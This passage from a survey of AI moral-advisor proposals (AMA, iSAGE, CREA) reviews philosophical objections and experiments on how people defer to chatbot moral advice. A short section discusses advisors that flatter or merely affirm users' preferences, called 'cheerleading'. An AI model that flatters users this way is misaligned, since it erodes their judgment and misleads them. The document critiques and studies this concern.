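Liu and colleagues think a narrower advisor, for doctors facing ethical dilemmas, would be more realistic. Hospitals already hold large amounts of patient data and employ clinical ethicists who could help design it. Doctors often lack time, and many learn the same four principles in training: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. The software might help, for example, when a patient refuses an obviously beneficial treatment and it is unclear whether they have the capacity to decide.

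They are cautious even about this. An advisor trained on past decisions would repeat the faults in those decisions, so they think a police version trained on past policing would be unlikely to give ethical advice about Black citizens. IBM Watson, one of Giubilini and Savulescu's models for the AMA, made unsafe recommendations for cancer treatment. It optimised only for disease-free survival and could not take account of what individual patients valued. Doctors could also lose their moral skills by relying on such a tool.

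Restricting the advisor to medicine would solve the problem of unstable personal values, because the program would work from the profession's principles instead of the user's own values. That may well be better for patients, who shouldn't receive different care because their doctors have different moral outlooks, but it gives up the personal tailoring that defines the AMA. It also leaves the hardest step undone, because the four principles include no rule for how much weight each should have when they conflict.

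### Mentors who disagree

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, object that the AMA bypasses the spoken and written arguments through which people have made moral progress. They think designers of moral advisors assume more moral knowledge than anyone has. In one of Haidt's experiments, people condemned a story about consensual sex between a brother and sister who used contraception, but many could not explain why. Volkman and Gabriels conclude that people who understand their own moral views so poorly cannot settle moral questions and program the answers into a machine.

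Volkman and Gabriels describe a dilemma for auxiliary advisors. An advisor that only serves the user's existing values preserves pluralism but improves her very little. If it pushes her towards particular values, anyone who does not already share them must obey the machine or carry on as before. The first half describes the basic AMA well, but the second overlooks persuasion. A person can change her values because an argument convinces her, and Volkman and Gabriels rely on this in their own proposal.

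They also question the traits that Giubilini and Savulescu took from Firth's ideal observer for the AMA. They argue that consistency is not always good, because killing in self-defence breaks a moral rule but differs from killing for gain. But the facts of the two killings differ, so the AMA could treat them differently and still meet Giubilini and Savulescu's weak standard of consistency. The example is a stronger objection to a filter that forbids all advice to kill.

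Their other example is Rosa Parks, who broke the law in Alabama in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat, and then refused to pay the fine. An advisor that favoured compliance with existing norms would have told her to give up the seat. An AMA would not have to, since a user can give legality no weight. But Giubilini and Savulescu justify the filters partly by pointing to principles that society already enforces, and Alabama was enforcing segregation. They would have to appeal to the content of the principles they name, such as mutual respect, rather than to the fact that society enforces them.

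Volkman and Gabriels propose a collection of "AI mentors", each trained in one tradition of moral thought. Virtual versions of Epictetus, Confucius and Socrates would argue with the user and with each other. Volkman and Gabriels find Lara and Deckers's neutral questioner too bland, since the real Socrates was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". The user would decide what to take from the debate. Volkman and Gabriels accept that this would make moral improvement harder and that a discussion might end without an answer.

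Volkman and Gabriels's mentors would expose a user to views she had not chosen, which the AMA does poorly. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest linking it to other people "with similar values", but that would mostly repeat her own opinions. However, Volkman and Gabriels judge improvement by how clearly, cogently, profoundly and sensitively a person takes part in moral discussion, and someone could do all of this very well and still treat other people badly.

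### Authority and inspiration

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, explain more precisely what is wrong with following moral advice. They compare two ways Sonja could learn from Rahij that it is raining. If he tells her and she takes his word for it, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she sees for herself, he "inspires" her, in their terminology, and her knowledge does not depend on whether he is trustworthy.

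Deference works well for facts, but Landes and colleagues give three reasons to avoid it in ethics. First, deference can pass on the knowledge that stealing from a friend is wrong but not an understanding of why, and a person without that understanding will struggle with unfamiliar cases. Second, people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, because otherwise they rely on others to notice when an authority is mistaken. Third, virtue requires practice, and someone who becomes vegan only because a philosopher told her to may behave well without appreciating what was wrong with her earlier behaviour.

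Landes and colleagues therefore distinguish *authority machines*, which issue advice for people to follow, from *inspiration machines*, which help people make up their own minds. For example, an authority machine would tell someone to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an inspiration machine might ask why someone would choose the pizza. They class the AMA as an authority machine and the Socratic assistant as an inspiration machine.

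Their own account makes this classification less certain. They say that the user's attitude matters as much as the wording, so a pointed question can work as an order and a plain assertion can prompt reflection. A ranked list could have either effect. Their verdict also depends on whether the advisor gives reasons. An AMA that showed which of the user's criteria put one restaurant above another would give her reasons to examine. Giubilini and Savulescu could add this feature without changing the rest of the design.

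Landes and colleagues also argue that a user who loses her AMA will be no better than she was before she had it. This is probably true of someone who merely followed its advice, but it is not always an objection, since glasses are worth having even though they improve a person's sight only while she wears them.

Deskilling would be more serious, because it would leave the user worse off than before. As evidence, Landes and colleagues offer an analogy with satellite navigation, which seems to weaken people's sense of direction. How far the analogy holds depends on what the AMA replaces. A shopper who chose eggs by the picture on the box has little moral skill to lose, but an official who lets the program balance liberty against public health has a good deal to lose.

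### Better decisions or better motives

Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of moral enhancement. Landes and colleagues count something as moral enhancement only if it improves people's motives, a definition they take partly from Persson and Savulescu. The AMA is meant mostly to improve decisions, so it meets this definition only if it also makes people care more about doing right.

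O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, separate these aims using the example of Flora, who cares about animals and the environment and is deciding what to order for lunch. She might conclude that she ought to be vegetarian but order the roast beef anyway, failing to act on her judgment. She might misapply her values because she wrongly believes that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. Or she might begin to doubt the values themselves and wonder whether she has given animals too little weight.

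The AMA is best suited to correcting Flora's mistake about the beef. Lara and Deckers, like Volkman and Gabriels, want more help with her doubts about her values. None of the proposals has a convincing remedy for the failure of motivation in the roast beef case. Lara and Deckers admit that their assistant cannot directly correct such failures, and they hope that good arguments will change what people want. Landes and colleagues share much the same hope when they say that inspiration machines improve motives. Yet they also describe someone who knows she should give her spare money to charity and keeps spending it on frivolous things. More questions about her reasons may not help her, because she already knows what she should do.

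O'Neill and colleagues also distinguish help given before a decision, which can include training, from help given on the spot. Flora could use both, since Socratic questioning suits advance preparation and a ranked list suits an immediate choice. She could spend an evening arguing about how much animals matter, then at lunch ask only which dish fits her conclusion.

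## Advisors built on language models, 2024 to 2026

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could give Flora both kinds of help. It could argue with her for an evening about animals and then tell her which dish fits her conclusion. In November 2024, Giubilini and Savulescu, with Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Cristina Voinea and Brian Earp, proposed a new advisor built on such a model. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) calls it iSAGE, for "individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics", and argues for it partly by criticizing the AMA.

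They now think the AMA relies too much on a static set of values that the user has to state. They accept Liu and colleagues' argument that values shift with context and experience, and add that people often don't know what they value until they have made a choice. One of their examples is an environmentalist whose family lives a long flight away. She has to decide whether protecting the environment or seeing her family matters more to who she is, and introspection may not tell her.

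A user of the AMA has to notice and report changes in her values, whereas iSAGE would look for those changes in her data.

### How iSAGE would work

Giubilini and colleagues start from the view that people learn what they value partly by looking inward and partly by drawing conclusions from what they have done and felt. Close friends can draw such conclusions too, and sometimes see a pattern that the person has missed. iSAGE would do the same for its user.

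The user would choose the training material: reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about dilemmas, and perhaps speech recordings and records of online behaviour. Developers would then fine-tune a language model on it, which means training the model further on a small body of text so that its output reflects that text. The system could later draw on email, financial accounts and fitness trackers. It could run on the user's own computer to protect privacy.

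When a user asked for advice, iSAGE would reply that the kind of person who made her past choices ranks the values *x* and *y* above *z*, and would therefore probably choose *a* over *b*. It would also report its confidence, the factors it had used and the weight it gave each. A user who disagreed could then see where the disagreement lay.

iSAGE's sample reply predicts what someone like the user *would* do, whereas the AMA would tell her what she *ought* to do if she holds certain principles. Someone who has broken her last five promises will probably break the sixth, but her record is no reason to break it. Such a prediction is advice only if the user wants to remain the kind of person it describes.

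Giubilini and colleagues describe their contribution as "theoretical only". They had not built or tested iSAGE, and the evidence they cite is indirect. In one experiment, for example, language models predicted people's preferences from short profiles with over 80% accuracy, but only for high-confidence predictions. Predictions about hard moral choices may well not be among those.

### Lapses and values

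Their main example is Alex, who cares about family and loyalty. She calls her parents every week and visits every holiday, until she takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE would alert her that she is visiting less often and suggest video calls before her next trips. It would also show her that her values have shifted over the past year from family and loyalty toward career and success, so that she can decide whether she wants this change.

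These two messages conflict because the first describes the missed visits as a failure to live up to a value Alex still holds, and the second describes them as evidence that she holds it less. Her calendar would look the same in both cases, and also if she had taken the job to pay for her parents' care.

The conflict goes back to the case for the AMA, which was that people often fall short of their own values. If so, behavior is unreliable evidence of what people value, and an advisor that learns from it will mistake some lapses for values. Someone who repeatedly resolves to drink less and fails could end up with an advisor that ranks drinking above her health.

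Giubilini and colleagues reply that iSAGE would show users the gap between their stated and lived values. Someone who supports climate action but has a carbon-intensive lifestyle would see both facts together, in what they call a "moral mirror", and could change either her conduct or her ideals. This works if the program keeps the records of her stated and lived values apart. Fine-tuning one model on her essays and her spending would tend to blend them, so it would be safer to store her stated values separately, in words she can read and edit. That would bring back a large part of the AMA's design. The mirror also can't show her whether to change her conduct or her ideals, and giving up an ideal is often the easier way to become consistent.

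In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) argues that the advisor should do more than display the gap. He proposes "co-reasoning", in which the user takes part in the deliberation and the advisor pushes her to confront unexplained differences between her stated values, the values she aspires to and her behaviour. Alex could then explain the missed visits before the program drew a conclusion from them. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz replies in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that personalised advice risks turning structural injustice into a problem of individual self-improvement. If Alex's employer demands unreasonable hours, for example, scheduling video calls does not reduce them.

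Giubilini and colleagues mention a similar worry among the risks of their own proposal. They also list these:

- An environmentalist who learns how far she falls short might give up on the cause.
- The program might reveal something distressing, such as that a user's sexual orientation is not what she thought.
- Users might lose confidence in their own view of themselves, which could lead to a kind of moral deskilling.
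- Users might attend only to the parts of their lives that the program can measure, or treat moral development as a game.
- Its predictions might fulfil themselves.

### Personal or general advice

Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, opposes personalising moral advisors at all. As Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise her argument in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, a personalised advisor extrapolates conservatively from a user's existing commitments, which leaves the user less room to develop morally. Leuenberger prefers a general advisor that shows users competing views.

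Her objection counts more against iSAGE than against the AMA. A new vegetarian could change her AMA's criteria in a minute, but iSAGE would still have data from the years when she ate meat. Giubilini and colleagues suggest that iSAGE could consult a model of someone the user admires, such as Peter Singer. This would bring in an outside view, though the user would choose whose.

Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, answers that the case against personalised advisors also implies limits on general ones. The case rests on what he calls the asystematicity of truth. Roughly, truths about what matters don't fit together into one consistent system, so a program cannot reliably infer the answer to a new moral question from those it already has.

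A general chatbot may also have moral leanings. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Developers would have to design for the variety that Leuenberger wants.

### Flattery

Chatbots can also simply agree with their users. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, argues that people need resistance to develop critical judgment, and that technology tends to remove that resistance. Good friends and teachers don't approve of all our ideas. An advisor that mainly affirms its user's preferences might therefore hinder her moral development, and Richter names both the AMA and iSAGE as examples.

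Richter's charge is too broad, and it is supported by an argument but no measurements. The AMA would accept the user's principles (within its filters) but not necessarily her conduct. It would tell an animal lover who orders factory-farmed chicken that she is breaking her own rule. iSAGE could show users such an unflattering picture of themselves that its designers worry about discouraging them. But Richter is right that neither system would reliably challenge the principles themselves, and either could slide into the "cheerleading" that Liu and colleagues warned of.

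Richter thinks prompts to reflect might help but says researchers would have to test them. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have built a prototype, CONSIDER, that is designed to provide resistance. It presents users with opposing opinions on divisive subjects, such as abortion or immigration, to help them understand their own values better, whether or not they change their minds. The team thinks systems like the AMA help with inconsistent reasoning but not with conflicts between internally coherent outlooks.

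### What people do with AI moral advice

The main experiments on AI moral advice have not used advisors that work from each user's own principles, so they are relevant to the AMA only where they show how people treat advice in general.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, examined whether people follow a chatbot because of its arguments. In May 2023, they gave an online sample the "bridge" dilemma, which asks whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to his death to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing him, either with an argument or as a verdict alone. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor", but all of it came from answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022. The analysis covers 1,269 people,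 and the table shows the percentage who judged it right to push after reading the advice.

| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", verdict only | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Adding an argument had no statistically significant effect, even though participants found advice with one more plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out of it and find a justification afterwards.

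Every participant in the experiment received advice, so it does not show how far either recommendation moved people from their starting point. It also excludes participants who could not correctly recall the advice or its source, which may make the influence look larger. But it raises a problem for iSAGE, and for an AMA that explained its rankings, because both rely on users examining the reasons. An AMA's reasons would at least refer to criteria the user chose, so she could check them more easily than a general argument about sacrificing one person for five.

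Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) reported similar findings in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Participants considering everyday dilemmas trusted human advisors more than language models, but found both equally persuasive. When participants talked with a real model, its past performance did not affect how persuasive it was. Giving good reasons was no more persuasive than giving none, although absurd reasons may have put participants off. Users therefore seem to notice when an explanation is ridiculous, but iSAGE needs them to be much more discerning than that.

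People sound more cautious when researchers ask them about trust. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four preregistered studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, with over 2,600 participants. Participants trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones, even when both gave identical advice, and they were especially wary of utilitarian advice. That wariness matters less for the AMA, which would give utilitarian advice only to users whose principles called for it. But even participants who agreed with the AI expected to disagree with it in future, which suggests that the AMA would need to do more than match a user's views to win her trust.

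*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, found similar doubts. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody who had a robot advisor reported following it blindly. These reports are weak evidence of how much the advice influenced people, since participants in Landes, Francis and Everett's first study also trusted the machine less and were persuaded anyway.

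People may become less wary of AI advice once they see that it can be good. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and compared the column's answers with GPT-4's. The 187 judges included laypeople, MBA students, and a panel of scholars and clergy. They found the two sources about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. A second experiment tested how willing 642 people were to accept the advice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people felt more positively about AI advice after seeing how good it could be.

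The study shows that a general chatbot can write advice people value, which makes it a serious competitor to the AMA. Current models may well do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. But the judges rated how useful the advice seemed, not whether it led anyone to act better. GPT-4 also answered without knowing the judges' principles, so the study doesn't test Giubilini and Savulescu's claim that advice should start from the user's own values.

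### A test of moral reasoning

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, tested something closer to the AMA's job of applying broad values such as fairness to particular cases. Their benchmark, AMAeval, splits this into two tasks. The first is to turn an abstract value into a rule for a particular case, such as what sanctity requires of a doctor whose dying patient asks for help to end their life. The second is to judge whether an action and its consequences fit that rule.

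Galatolo and colleagues ran the test on 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Phi and Qwen 2.5 families. In one half, the models graded existing pieces of reasoning, and the researchers compared these grades with human judges' grades. The best model on the first task, which had five possible grades, matched the humans 42% of the time. The best on the second, which had two possible grades, matched them 71% of the time. In the other half, the models wrote the reasoning themselves. Gemma 3 12B did best, with 80% of its answers passing on the first task and 98% on the second. Those figures are less impressive than they look, because another language model marked the answers, and it had agreed with human judges only 75% of the time. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest overall score, 62 out of 100.

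So interpreting a value was harder for these models than applying a rule, as one would expect from the AMA's design. The scores are a poor guide to what advisors could do in late 2026, because Galatolo and colleagues left out closed models and reasoning models, and much stronger models have appeared since. The researchers also chose to supply the values themselves, because they think that an advisor working only from its user's principles risks becoming an "echo chamber".

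### An advisor that seeks reflective equilibrium

In September 2026, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, went further and published a working advisor, CREA. It turns reflective equilibrium into a procedure of up to 20 steps, in four stages:

1. The program gives an intuitive judgment about a dilemma, retrieves relevant ethical principles and checks whether they agree. If they do, it goes straight to the final stage.
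2. If they conflict, it looks for alternatives and scores the reasons for and against each. If it cannot find a way to adjust the judgment or the principles, it stops and explains why.
3. It adopts a judgment whose supporting score beats its opposing score by at least 30 points. Otherwise it makes a further adjustment.
4. It reviews the result for consistency, justification and likely consequences.

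At five of the steps, CREA can consult several language models, so objections don't all come from the model that made the first judgment. Kim and Ahn used GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3. They compared four set-ups: one model running the whole procedure, one model with the work divided among specialised agents, the same agents consulting all five models, and a version that added a library of principles and past cases. Each set-up ran 500 times on 20 dilemmas.

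Dividing the work among agents did not by itself improve the advice. Consulting five models raised the score for justification from 4.66 to 4.79 out of 5, and adding the library raised it to 4.83. But the full system's overall average was almost the same as the single model's (4.49 against 4.50), and it took 207 seconds per dilemma instead of 56. A low score for following the procedure partly explains the full system's average. Kim and Ahn attribute that low score largely to their scoring method, in which scorers saw all the single model's steps together but the other systems' steps one at a time.

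A more basic reason to doubt the scores is that the five models that produced the advice also graded it. In an earlier test of the same procedure with other models, the models' average score was 4.25, while five human experts who looked at 25 of the runs gave an average of 3.85. The library's small benefit is also uncertain, because the program could look up its own earlier answers to the same dilemma.

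CREA also differs from the AMA in that it can reach equilibrium without the user changing her mind about anything, because its first intuition comes from a language model and its principles come from a library. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted the user to reach equilibrium herself. She might still learn from reading CREA's steps, but Kim and Ahn did not test the system on users. They propose comparing people who decide alone, people who use an ordinary chatbot and people who use CREA.
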